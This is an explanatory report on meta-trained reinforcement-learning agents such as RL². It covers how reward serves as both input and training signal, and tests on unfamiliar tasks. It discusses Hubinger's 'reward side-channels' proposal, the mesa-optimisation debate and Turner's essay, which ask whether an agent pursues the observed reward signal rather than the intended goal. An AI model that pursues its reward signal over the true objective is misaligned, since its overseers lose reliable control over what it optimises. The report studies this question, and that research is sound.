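# How meta-trained reinforcement-learning agents behave on unfamiliar tasks and under altered rewards

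## How a meta-trained agent learns, and where reward enters

Meta-reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can then learn new tasks of the same kind from its own experience, without further changes to its program. Researchers know less about what such an agent does when the new task is of a different kind, or when someone alters the reward it receives. It might still pursue the goal it was trained on, pursue whatever reward it now receives, or act as if it faced one of its old tasks.

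Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent on a single task by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Researchers describe the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state (the dynamics) and a rule that assigns rewards to actions (the reward function). The agent's policy, now usually a neural network, turns observations into probabilities over actions. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by high total reward become more likely. Learning this way is slow. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) noted that the best Atari-playing agents of the time needed tens of thousands of attempts per game, or nearly 40 days of continuous play, while a human player needed two hours. They attributed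 the difference to the lack of a good prior, since the agent starts each game knowing nothing about games.

### The outer loop and the inner loop

Meta-training builds that prior by training the agent's ability to learn. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook that has to work in a stranger's kitchen. Each kitchen is a separate task, with the pots in a different cupboard. Training from scratch in each home would take too long and might be dangerous, so the maker trains the robot in many practice kitchens, where it learns how to adapt to a new one.

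Meta-training draws a task at random and gives the agent one lifetime in it, which is a series of attempts that each run from the task's starting state to its end. The agent keeps its memory throughout the lifetime, so it can use what it learned in earlier attempts. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's weights to increase the total reward from many such lifetimes, and the process repeats with new tasks. These weight updates are the outer loop, and the learning in the agent's memory within a lifetime is the inner loop.

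Beck and colleagues write the quantity that the outer loop maximises, the outer objective, as

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid M,\theta)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{HT}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $M$ for a task and $p(M)$ for the distribution of training tasks. $\tau$ is the complete record of one lifetime, which depends on both the task and the weights. $H$ is the number of attempts in a lifetime and $T$ the number of steps in each. $r_t$ is the reward the task gives at step $t$, or the true reward, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. So $J$ is the discounted true reward the agent collects over a whole lifetime, averaged over the training tasks.

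Because the sum covers a lifetime rather than a single attempt, an agent can raise $J$ by using its first attempt to gather information. The average covers only tasks that $p(M)$ can produce, so two agents that behave identically on those tasks have the same $J$, even if they behave differently on all others.

### One step of RL²

Two groups published the same basic design in 2016: Duan and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI, who named it RL², and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, at DeepMind. (Their vocabularies clash. Duan and colleagues call a lifetime a trial and an attempt an episode, while for Wang and colleagues an episode is the whole lifetime.) Both used a recurrent neural network, one that carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state is the agent's memory. In symbols, a step looks like this:

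$$h_t=f_\theta(s_t,\,a_{t-1},\,r_{t-1},\,h_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t,h_t)$$

At each step, the network receives the current observation $s_t$, the agent's last action $a_{t-1}$ and the reward $r_{t-1}$ it earned. Duan and colleagues add a flag that marks the end of an attempt. The network combines these inputs with the old hidden state $h_{t-1}$ to compute a new one, $h_t$. A final layer turns $h_t$ into a probability for each action. The agent draws its action $a_t$ from those probabilities, and the environment returns a new observation and reward. The first step has no previous action or reward, so Duan and colleagues feed in placeholders. They enter the reward as a plain number, without rescaling.

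The hidden state changes at every step and carries over from one attempt to the next within a lifetime. It resets to its initial value when the lifetime ends, so the agent carries no memory of one task into the next. The weights change only during training. The experimenter freezes them at test, so anything the agent learns from then on is stored in the hidden state.

In Duan and colleagues' maze experiment, an agent had two attempts to find a target in a randomly generated maze, which it saw from the inside. It earned 1 for reaching the target, and lost 0.04 per time step and 0.001 for each collision with a wall. After training, its successful routes in mazes it had never seen averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second. Its weights didn't change between attempts, so the improvement came from memory. The agent still occasionally forgot where it had found the target and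 searched again.

Wang and colleagues worked mostly with bandits, problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. In their simplest experiment, each of two arms paid 1 with a hidden probability, which was redrawn for every lifetime of 100 pulls. They trained the network for 20,000 lifetimes, then set the learning rate to zero and measured regret, the expected reward lost compared with always pulling the better arm. The network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed methods, but higher regret than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. These results average the best five of 100 training configurations, so they show the method's potential more than its typical performance.

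The learning procedure that forms in the agent's hidden state need not resemble the outer algorithm that trained it. Wang and colleagues gave an agent bandits whose payout probabilities drifted slowly in some lifetimes and fast in others, without telling it which. Its choices fitted a learning rule that updated faster when the payouts were more volatile. In another test, an agent trained with a "model-free" algorithm, which builds no explicit model of the task, behaved in a way that neuroscientists usually take as a sign of planning with a model, though Wang and colleagues warned that this behaviour has other possible explanations.

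### The two jobs of reward

During training, the network receives each step's reward as an input at the next step, and the outer-loop algorithm uses the same reward to adjust the weights. Once the experimenter freezes the weights, reward is just another input, like a pixel in the agent's view, and affects behaviour only through how the trained network processes it.

Meta-trained agents rely heavily on the reward they receive as input. When Wang and colleagues removed that input and left the others in place, the agents' performance fell to chance on all of the bandit tasks, even the easiest.

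The agent does not necessarily treat a larger reward as a better one. Another of Wang and colleagues' bandits had eleven arms and lifetimes of five pulls. One "target" arm gave a reward of 5, nine others gave 1, and the eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1 depending on which arm was the target: 0.2 if it was the second arm, 0.9 if it was the ninth. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once, then used its other four pulls on the target. Ignoring discounting, that plan averages a total reward of 20.55, against 11 for trying the other ten arms one by one. The agent uses the eleventh arm's reward to identify the target, so 0.2 from that arm is no worse than 0.9. The network receives both the reward and the clue through the same input, and training determines how it uses that input.

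At test, the reward the agent receives as input (the observed reward) is separate from the reward used to score it (the true reward), so an experimenter can change one and leave the other alone. In the maze, one could feed the agent a 1 whenever it hit a wall and still score it on reaching the target. Standard training keeps observed and true reward equal at every step. An agent that pursued the observed reward would then behave the same as one that pursued the true reward and have the same $J$, so good performance in training does not show which of them the outer loop has produced. The two rewards can also be made to differ during training. Beck and colleagues describe a variant called E-RL², which encourages exploration by counting the rewards of the first few attempts as zero in the outer loop.

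An ordinary policy with no memory and no reward input maps the current observation to action probabilities, $\pi(a\mid s)$. Beck and colleagues note that this suffices for standard reinforcement learning, where the task never changes. But if we freeze the policy's weights and reverse the sign of every reward, it will act exactly as before, and only its score will differ. A policy that also remembers its actions can respond to their payoffs only if the observations reveal them, which they do not in a bandit.

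Many later agents replace the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. At each step the transformer reads its context, a stored record of past observations, actions and rewards, which serves the same purpose as the hidden state. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in-context reinforcement learning for this kind of adaptation, in which the weights stay fixed and performance improves as the context fills. According to *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025), Melo showed in 2022 that transformers can learn in much the same way as RL². AMAGO and DeepMind's Adaptive Agent also keep reinforcement learning in the outer loop.

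Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer learn by imitation, so reward never adjusts their weights directly. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first learns to predict the actions in another algorithm's learning histories, and the second learns to predict the best action given a record of experience. Both receive reward as an input from the start, although reward also helped to shape the behaviour they imitate.

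### What counts as unfamiliar

A task can be new to an agent without being unfamiliar. Duan and colleagues tested their agent on 1,000 new mazes, but the same generator had produced the training mazes. Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, call a task out-of-distribution if it has zero probability in training and a positive probability at test. It makes sense to count tasks that are very rare in training as out-of-distribution too. For example, if the reward probabilities of a bandit's two arms are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, both will be below 1% about once in 10,000 draws. Wang and colleagues' 20,000 training lifetimes would contain about two such cases, hardly enough to tune the weights for them.

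RL² is not guaranteed to work on such tasks. Xiong and colleagues explain that the network may be unable to represent the new task in its hidden state, or its frozen weights may misinterpret that state, and unlimited experience would not help. Methods that continue to adjust the weights at test time can in principle keep improving.

A task can be unfamiliar in several ways, one of which is a change in dynamics, which alters the effects of actions. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes simulated walking robots with varying body mass or ground friction. Familiar tasks use 0.66 to 1.52 times the normal value, and the out-of-distribution tests use 0.44 to 0.53 times and 1.95 to 2.25 times.

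Changing the reward function changes which behavior is rewarded but not the physics of the environment. In *Meta-DT* (2024), a simulated four-legged "ant" must run in a particular direction. The training directions cover three quarters of a circle, and the test directions lie in the remaining quarter. The true and observed rewards change together, so an agent pursuing either one should do the same thing. The test can therefore show whether the agent adapts, but not which of the two rewards it pursues.

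An experimenter can separate them only by changing the range or meaning of the reward signal while keeping the task and the score the same. The network may then do badly simply because it was never trained on the new values. In one of Duan and colleagues' task families, nearly all rewards fall between about −3 and 5, so the network gets no practice with a reward of 100. In the eleven-armed bandit, Wang and colleagues gave each possible payout its own input unit, so a payout outside the list would have no unit. Changing what the reward means raises a similar difficulty. Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, point out that typical networks of this type are affected when their inputs and outputs are reshuffled. The weights encode what each input stands for, and reversing or relabelling the reward breaks that association.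 Failure under an altered reward can therefore result from an unfamiliar signal as well as from the pursuit of a different goal.

Lifetime length can also differ between training and testing. Duan and colleagues trained an agent on two attempts per maze and then allowed it five. In 5-by-5 mazes, the size used in training, it still succeeded more than 99% of the time on every attempt, but its average route lengthened from 39.1 steps on the second attempt to 42.6 on the third and 43.9 on the fifth. They also tested it in 9-by-9 mazes. The second route was as short as the first or shorter in 71.4% of these, compared with 91.7% of the smaller ones. The larger mazes also allowed four times as many steps per attempt, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of layout from the effect of length.

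All these differences are between training and test, and the task stays fixed for the whole lifetime. A task can also change partway through a lifetime, which Run and Ding (2026) treat as a separate problem in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*. The agent's memory then holds evidence about the old task, and an agent that handles new but stable tasks well may still fail after the change.

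## Three explanations and what each predicts

In 2019 Evan Hubinger proposed an experiment, which he called "reward side-channels", to find out whether an agent pursues the reward signal it sees or a goal stored in its own weights. The experimenter trains an agent that receives the previous step's reward as part of its observation, as RL² agents already do. At test, the experimenter alters the reward the agent sees and measures how far it keeps earning the original reward and how far it switches to the altered one.

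Hubinger expected that an agent that had internalised its goal, with weights encoding something like "reach the target", would keep pursuing that goal when the reward it sees changes. It would either continue to earn the old reward or do badly by both measures. An agent that had instead learned to infer its goal from the reward signal would do badly by the old reward and well by the new one. Hubinger found this second outcome more interesting because it bears on whether people can train an agent to accept correction.

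The proposal included two comparison groups. Agents in the first never receive their reward, while agents in the second see in advance what reward each available action would bring. An agent in the second group needs no memory because it can always pick the action with the highest reward, which is about the simplest policy the outer loop could find.

If an agent does badly by both measures, that is weak evidence of an internalised goal, because an unfamiliar signal can have the same effect. Following the new reward seems to be much better evidence that the agent gets its goal from the signal, although the mathematics of meta-training provides another explanation.

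### Reward as evidence about the task

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that a meta-trained agent acts Bayes-optimally if the outer loop succeeds completely. This means it chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, given the training distribution and everything it has observed in the current lifetime.

Suppose the outer loop has sampled a vast number of lifetimes, many of which began with the same ten steps of observations, actions and rewards. The agent cannot tell these lifetimes apart, so it has to behave the same way in all of them. They come from different tasks, roughly in proportion to each task's posterior probability under Bayes' rule. The behaviour that scores best across the group is therefore the one that is best on average when tasks are weighted by those probabilities. The sampling of tasks already applies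 this weighting, so nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the agent.

Such an agent behaves as if it kept a belief $b_t(M)$, the probability that it is in task $M$ given its experience so far. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, write the update with reward as a separate piece of evidence. If the agent can see everything except which task it is in, their formula simplifies to

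$$b_{t+1}(M)=\frac{P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,M)\;P(r_t\mid s_t,a_t,s_{t+1},M)\;b_t(M)}{\sum_{M'}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,M')\;P(r_t\mid s_t,a_t,s_{t+1},M')\;b_t(M')}$$

The first factor is the probability that task $M$ would lead to the state the agent has just reached, and the second is the probability that $M$ would give the reward it has just received. The agent multiplies its old belief by both, and the denominator makes the new beliefs add up to 1. The starting belief $b_0(M)$ is the task prior, the training distribution $p(M)$. The agent's choice of action doesn't count as evidence, because it chose without knowing the task.

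The agent also needs a rule for choosing actions. For bandits, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, give one that in slightly simplified notation reads

$$Q(a\mid b)=\sum_r P(r\mid a,b)\left[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(a'\mid b')\right]$$

$Q(a\mid b)$ is the value of pulling arm $a$ when the belief is $b$, and $b'$ is the updated belief after the agent sees reward $r$. $Q$ is zero at the end of the lifetime. The optimal agent pulls the arm with the highest $Q$. This formula uses reward both as an amount to add to the total and as the evidence that changes $b$ to $b'$. In standard training the same number is used for both, so training doesn't determine what the agent should do when the amount added differs from the number used as evidence.

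The belief formula has some odd consequences outside training. A task with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the agent sees. The formula only compares tasks with one another, so it doesn't show when all of them fit badly. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) calls such agents "ambiguity-neutral", meaning that they act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. If no training task could have produced the latest reward, the formula divides zero by zero and is undefined, but a real network still picks an action. Ortega and colleagues note that the network's behaviour on combinations of input and memory that never occurred in training depends on how well it generalises.

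### Do trained agents match the theory?

All of this describes a perfectly trained agent, and real training might fall well short. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the theory with a network that predicts tosses of a coin with unknown bias. The optimal predictor needs only the number of heads and tails so far, and after $t$ tosses with $n_H$ heads it gives the next head a probability of $(n_H+1)/(t+2)$. A head followed by a tail should therefore lead to the same memory state as a tail followed by a head. They trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states, which formed nearly the same lattice as the theoretical counts.

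Mikulik and colleagues tested the idea more systematically on 14 sets of tasks for which they could calculate the optimal behaviour. Ten were prediction problems, such as guessing the next draw from an unknown distribution, and four were two-armed bandits. Each lifetime lasted 20 steps. For every set, they trained ten recurrent networks from different random starting weights and compared them with the Bayes-optimal agent over 500 lifetimes.

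Mikulik and colleagues first compared the trained networks' behaviour with the optimal agent's. On prediction tasks they measured the distance between the two agents' probabilities. On bandit tasks they measured the difference in reward, because several different policies can be optimal. The trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimal agent by these measures, but in Wang and colleagues' experiment the network did worse than the Gittins index. The amount of training may explain the difference. Mikulik and colleagues trained their bandit agents for 100 million steps, while Wang and colleagues trained theirs for about two million and used lifetimes five times as long.

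Mikulik and colleagues also tracked the networks during training. The ten networks differed early on and then converged on the optimal behaviour.

Last, they compared the agents' internal states. They trained a second network to translate one agent's memory states into the other's, then checked whether the translated state led to the same output. Translating from the meta-trained agent to the optimal one worked well. The reverse was less reliable, probably because the trained networks store details that the optimal agent discards, such as the order of the coin tosses. The bandit evidence is weaker than it looks because even untrained networks had memory states that translated well. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to large random networks, which tend to give every history its own state.

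Alver and Precup studied what an RL² agent's memory carries from one attempt to the next. They compared an ordinary RL² agent with one whose memory they wiped after every attempt. After the first attempt, they told the wiped agent which task it was in. On a bandit where one of two arms always gave a reward of 1 and the other gave nothing, both agents averaged 9.5 out of 10, the average score from guessing once and then always choosing correctly. They also performed alike in a corridor with a goal at one end or the other. Alver and Precup conclude that the RL² agent's memory holds a belief about the task. But with only two tasks, knowing the task is the same as knowing where the reward is, so the result also fits an agent that only remembers where the reward was.

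These experiments support the Bayesian account for simple tasks drawn from the training distribution. Mikulik and colleagues tested longer lifetimes (30 steps), but not new kinds of task or altered rewards. They caution that the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy in more complex settings, or that training may not find it.

### The three explanations

The Bayesian account adds a third possibility to Hubinger's two. An agent that does well in training may be doing any of the following:

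- **Pursuing the outer objective.** The agent chooses the actions that it expects to earn the most true reward. It uses the observed reward as evidence of true reward, and can disregard it if other evidence is better.
- **Pursuing the observed reward.** The agent chooses the actions that it expects to produce the highest numbers at its reward input, whatever happens to true reward.
- **Relying on the task prior.** The agent uses the observed reward to work out which of its training tasks it is in, then does what worked in that task.

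All three explanations predict the same behaviour during training. The Bayes-optimal agent by definition maximises the outer objective, and it relies on the task prior to do so. It also maximises observed reward, because observed and true reward are equal in training. The explanations can only make different predictions when the agent meets something that training did not contain.

They also do not separate an agent's goals from its beliefs. An agent could pursue the observed reward while its task prior leads it to expect that reward where it always was in training. It would then look in the old places, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had internalised the old goal.

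### An altered reward that decides nothing

The easiest of Wang and colleagues' two-armed bandits shows how an apparently sensible test can fail. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Suppose it pulls the good arm and earns 1, but the experimenter shows it 0. A good arm pays nothing 10% of the time and a bad arm 90% of the time, so the agent's belief that it pulled the good arm falls from 0.5 to

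$$\frac{0.1\times0.5}{0.1\times0.5+0.9\times0.5}=0.1$$

The agent should now expect 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 from the arm it pulled and 0.82 from the other, and all three explanations predict that it will switch. If it relies on the task prior, it switches because it is probably in the task where the other arm is good. If it pursues the observed reward, it switches because it will probably see more 1s from the other arm. If it pursues the outer objective, it switches because the false 0 is its only evidence about true reward.

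Altering the reward for longer doesn't help distinguish the explanations. Suppose the experimenter swaps 0 and 1 on every pull. The good arm then shows a 1 on 10% of pulls and the bad arm on 90%, just as in an ordinary training lifetime with the arms reversed. The network receives the same inputs, so it must behave the same way and settle on the bad arm. Its true reward drops to about 0.1 per pull while its observed reward stays near 0.9. By Hubinger's criteria, it has followed the new reward and abandoned the old one, but an agent would do this whatever its goal.

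Showing 0 on every pull causes a different problem. The first 0 lowers the agent's belief in the arm it pulled to 0.1, so it tries the other arm. Another 0 there brings the belief back to 0.5. After 20 pulls, it has tried each arm ten times and its belief is still 0.5. The chance of ten zeros from each arm is about 1 in 29 billion in either training task, but the belief depends only on how likely the results are in one task relative to the other, and here they are equally likely. A person might suspect a broken machine, but a Bayes-optimal agent with this prior cannot, because its prior includes only the two training tasks.

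### Altering the clue in the eleven-armed bandit

Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit looks more promising. The agent uses the first of its five pulls on arm 11, and can work out from the small reward which of the other ten arms gives 5 instead of 1.

As a thought experiment, suppose the target is arm 2, but the experimenter shows the agent 0.9, the clue for arm 9, instead of 0.2. Wang and colleagues did not alter this reward. All three explanations predict that the agent will pull arm 9. An agent relying on the task prior identifies arm 9 as the target from the clue. An agent pursuing the observed reward pulls arm 9 because in training a 0.9 from arm 11 always meant that arm 9 would show a 5. An agent pursuing the outer objective also pulls it, since it has no other clue to the target.

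The test would still rule out a cruder explanation, that the agent simply repeats actions that bring larger rewards. If that were true, raising arm 11's reward from 0.2 to 0.9 would make the agent more inclined to pull it again. None of the three explanations predicts this, because every other arm gives a reward of at least 1.

If the experimenter alters nothing else, arm 9 then pays 1 and the agent is shown 1. No training task combines a clue of 0.9 with a payout of 1 from arm 9, so the belief formula gives no answer and the last three pulls depend on how the network generalises. If the experimenter also displays 5 for arm 9, the agent's inputs match a normal lifetime with arm 9 as the target. The displayed rewards total 20.9, while the true rewards total 4.2. As in the swapped two-armed bandit, we can't infer the agent's goal from its behaviour.

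A more drastic change does separate the explanations, at least in principle. Suppose arm 11 shows a 5 every time the agent pulls it. An agent pursuing the observed reward should stay there, since no arm ever shows more. An agent pursuing the outer objective could use the fact that arm 11 truly paid 1 or less in every training task. It should disregard the 5 and look for the target among the other ten arms, where even a random pull pays 1.4 on average. The task prior gives no definite prediction, because no training task has a 5 on arm 11.

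Even here, the result would be informative only if the agent left arm 11, which would be evidence that it was not pursuing the observed reward. Staying would not establish that it was, because an agent that saw a 5 did best throughout training by repeating its last action. A network that had learned this as a fixed rule would stay on arm 11 whatever its goal.

### A second source of information

The last version works better because the agent learned in training what arm 11 was worth, which gives it information about true reward beyond the reward it observes. Without such information, an agent pursuing true reward has to use the observed reward as its best estimate, so it acts just like an agent pursuing observed reward. To tell the two apart, an experimenter must give the agent a second source of information about true reward.

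An experimenter could add a lamp to the two-armed bandit that lights up whenever the true reward is 1. In training, the lamp is lit exactly when the reward input is 1. At test, the experimenter swaps 0 and 1 in the reward input and leaves the lamp alone. An agent pursuing the outer objective can now settle on the arm that lights the lamp more often, and an agent pursuing the observed reward can settle on the arm that shows more 1s. The task prior again makes no definite prediction, because the lamp and the reward input always matched in training.

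| Test | Outer objective | Observed reward | Task prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two arms: the first payout of 1 appears as 0 | Switches arms | Switches arms | Switches arms |
| Eleven arms: a clue of 0.2 appears as 0.9 | Pulls arm 9 | Pulls arm 9 | Pulls arm 9 |
| Eleven arms: arm 11 always appears to pay 5 | Leaves arm 11 | Stays on arm 11 | No definite prediction |
| Two arms with a lamp: 0 and 1 swapped, lamp accurate | Follows the lamp | Follows the number | No definite prediction |

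In many tasks, ordinary observations show the agent whether it has succeeded. For example, an agent in a maze can see whether it has reached the target. Ortega and colleagues' formal model assumes something similar, since it defines reward as a function of the agent's actions and observations. They add in a footnote that where this doesn't hold, the designer has to give the agent the reward as an explicit input. Bandits need this input, so they are convenient for studying how agents learn from reward but poorly suited to studying which reward agents pursue.

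The training data can also determine which signal the agent follows. If the number was sometimes wrong in training while the lamp was always right, and the outer loop scored the agent on true reward, the Bayes-optimal agent would follow the lamp when they disagreed. The outer-objective and task-prior explanations again predict the same behavior here. To separate them, an experimenter has to change the task itself, so that true and observed reward change together in a way the prior excludes. An agent that depends on its prior will keep treating the new task as one of the old ones, while an agent that can learn from reward more generally will adapt.

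### Does the inner loop have an objective?

So far, this report has used "pursuing" a reward to describe how an agent behaves. Researchers disagree about whether anything inside a meta-trained network counts as an objective. Much of the debate is about mesa-optimisation, a term from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues for when training produces a system that is itself an optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possibilities for those that score well on some objective.

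In 2020 Adam Scholl published *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, notes on related work and an interview with Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research. Botvinick said his group had trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks, and was surprised to find that a second learning algorithm had formed in the network's activity. Several readers took this as evidence that mesa-optimisation was likely and hard to avoid.

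Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result was "extremely basic RL theory". An agent that doesn't know which arm is best has to use its past rewards to decide. Reinforcement learning tends to find near-optimal policies, so one should expect it to find one that does this. Shah was happy to call this learning. But the experiments mainly measured behaviour, and an agent can behave well without searching internally, so Shah thought they gave almost no evidence that the weights encoded a search algorithm.

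Scholl replied that the original researchers knew machine learning well and were still surprised. He also pointed to the experiment in which Wang and colleagues' agent appeared to plan with a model, and he found it hard to imagine how Duan and colleagues' agent could find its way through mazes without something one could call search. Shah responded that if "search" is that broad, any generally intelligent policy performs it, and no particular experiment can make it more or less likely. Hubinger agreed with Shah that the result was no new evidence about what happens inside such networks, though his own paper had named RL² as one of the closest existing examples of mesa-optimisation.

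Mikulik and colleagues' results, published later that year, support Shah's point about behaviour. Their optimal bandit agent looks up precomputed Gittins indices, so it can act optimally without planning at the time. In the 0.9/0.1 bandit, the agent needs only a single running count. It can add or subtract one after each pull and choose an arm by the count's sign. The count tracks the Bayesian belief exactly, and the method uses neither search nor a stored objective.

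Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) argues that more capable agents may nevertheless learn to plan. It starts from a formula by Ortega and colleagues in which the agent averages over possible tasks, weighting the best action in each by the probability of that task. A network might approximate this average by sampling a few likely tasks, computing what to do in each and picking the action that does best overall. This process would look much like planning. Conjecture calls the evidence weak and accepts that the network might learn a shortcut instead.

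The argument also relies on the wrong formula. Ortega and colleagues derive that average for Thompson sampling, where the agent learns to imitate experts who know the task. In the eleven-armed bandit, such an expert would always pull the target arm, so an agent following the formula would never pull arm 11, but Wang and colleagues' agent pulled it first. The formula for $Q$ better describes an agent trained on reward. It also involves comparing possible futures, so both Conjecture's suggestion and a shortcut remain possible.

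Abram Demski's "Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control", a response to Scholl's post, distinguished two things that readers had conflated. In mesa-search, the trained network generates and compares possible plans. In mesa-control, it steers towards some outcome without comparing plans, much like a thermostat. Demski had drawn the underlying distinction in an earlier essay. *Selection vs Control* points out that a controller need not represent its goal explicitly. An observer has to infer the goal, and may find several that fit equally well. For example, the training behaviour of the agent with the running count fits the pursuit of true reward and of observed reward equally well, and nothing inside the agent supports one description over the other.

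Vaniver, a commenter on Scholl's post, doubted that the distinction mattered much. People can solve many problems exactly with calculus or approximately with simple linear estimates, and the estimates are often good enough. Similarly, a network made entirely of controllers might approximate search well enough to be just as capable. Vaniver instead distinguished task location, where the agent already knows what to do in every task and only has to find out which one it is in, from task learning, where it gains new abilities. Bandits clearly involve task location, which is also what the Bayesian account describes. Tests on unfamiliar tasks can help show whether an agent can do more than task location.

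In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner questions whether reinforcement learning produces agents that seek reward. He argues that reward shapes an agent's behaviour by changing its weights, but that this gives the agent no particular reason to value reward itself. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would qualify if it reliably gave up the pizza to get the reward. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent could meet it without any internal search or explicit representation of reward.

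The best objection to the claim is that it is too general. An agent that plans ahead and scores its plans by the reward it predicts is aiming for reward. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the weights directly without building a model of the environment.

Wang and colleagues trained their agents with a method of this type, so the essay applies to their outer loop. But its argument is mainly about how reward changes weights, and a meta-trained agent also receives reward as an input. The outer loop strengthens whatever use of that input earns more true reward, and the apparent planning in Wang and colleagues' agent suggests that a model-free outer loop does not guarantee a model-free inner one. The inner loop could seek high values of the reward input or use them only to identify the task. Turner's definition offers a way to find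 out which it does, provided the agent can tell whether it has completed the task without relying on the reward input. The pizza example meets this condition because the agent can see the pizza. In an ordinary bandit, the agent sees only the reward, so the choice Turner describes cannot arise.

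## Experiments that change the test task

In most experiments on unfamiliar tasks, researchers train an agent on one family of tasks and test it on another, and the agent still sees the reward used to score it. These experiments therefore can't show whether the agent pursues the observed reward or the true reward, but they can reveal whether it relies on the task prior.

### An ant that walked the wrong way

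In *Evolved Policy Gradients*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated four-legged ant to walk to a target it could not see. The reward at each step was the ant's speed towards the target. Every target lay to the right in training and to the left at test.

One paper compared RL² with two methods that change a network's weights at test time. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) looks for starting weights from which a few ordinary reinforcement-learning updates can solve a new task. The second method, which the paper introduced, learns a loss function, the quantity that training minimises, and uses it to train a new network from random weights.

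With targets on the right, RL² solved the task almost immediately. With targets on the left, it walked to the right but more slowly. Houthooft and colleagues take the lower speed as a sign that the agent detects an unexpected reward. MAML also walked the wrong way after one update, at about its usual speed. After ten updates, each using 8,192 steps of experience, it outperformed RL². The learned loss function did better still, training new ants to reach the left-hand targets quickly. That comparison may not be entirely fair, because the loss function also received the target's location, according to one passage.

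Under this reward, an ant that walks away from the target scores worse than one that stands still, so the RL² ant could have done better just by not moving. Lack of motor skill is an unlikely reason, because the ant began each run facing a random direction and so must have learned to set off at many angles to its own body. The slower walk shows that the reward input did affect its behaviour. But no training task had rewarded walking left, and an agent that uses reward only to choose among its training tasks would not be expected to turn round.

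### New levels of video games

Alver and Precup (2020), in *A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, tested RL² on two video games from Procgen, a collection that can generate any number of levels. In their modified version of Coinrun, a platform game, a coin lies at the far left or far right of the level. In Heist, the agent has to collect keys, unlock doors and reach a gem. In both games, the agent sees only a small area around itself. Unlike the ant, which got a reward at every step, it gets no reward until it reaches the target, when it receives 10. Each lifetime consisted of two attempts at the same level.

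Agents were trained on sets of 10 to 100,000 Procgen levels and tested on levels outside the set. With 100,000 training levels, the agent searched the level on its first attempt and went straight to the target on its second. Agents trained on small sets did much better on the training levels than on new ones, and closing this gap took about 10,000 levels. The gap was still large at the training set sizes Procgen's designers recommend, which are 200 levels for the easy versions and 500 for the regular ones.

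Alver and Precup also varied the difficulty, training agents on 100,000 levels that were all easy, all hard or mixed, and testing them on new mixed levels. Training on hard levels alone could prevent the agent from learning anything. In Heist, agents trained on easy levels could also cope with mixed ones, but in Coinrun only agents trained on mixed levels generalised. Alver and Precup suggest this is because a Heist agent can explore safely, whereas random exploration in Coinrun can kill the agent before it finds anything useful for its second attempt. If they are right, the Coinrun agents failed because they lacked information, and an agent with the right goal could have failed in the same way.

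RL² was the only meta-learning method that Alver and Precup managed to train on these games, and with enough levels it found the behaviour they considered optimal. They therefore overstate the result in a later paper, where they cite this study as evidence that RL² performs poorly when rewards are sparse.

### Knowing the task and knowing what to do

Alver and Precup's later paper, from 2021, compared RL² with an agent that was told its task but had its memory wiped between attempts. This agent trained under those conditions from the start, and it matched RL² in both learning curve and final score. They use the result to explain several failures of RL², reasoning that if its memory holds a belief about which training task it is in, the memory has nothing useful to hold when the task is new.

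They trained and tested the agents on the same two tasks, and think the experiment had to be this simple to be informative. But they also apply the explanation to the ant and to other published failures, where they did not repeat the comparison.

One of those failures is on Alchemy, a benchmark by Wang, King and colleagues (2021) in which the agent has to work out how potions transform stones, under rules that change from one lifetime to the next. Alver and Precup report that a memory-based agent did about as well as a random policy unless it received the task's identity during training. They suggest that Alchemy is too complex for the agent to form an accurate belief, which may be true. Alchemy draws its training and test puzzles from the same distribution, so this failure, unlike the ant's, was on a familiar kind of task.

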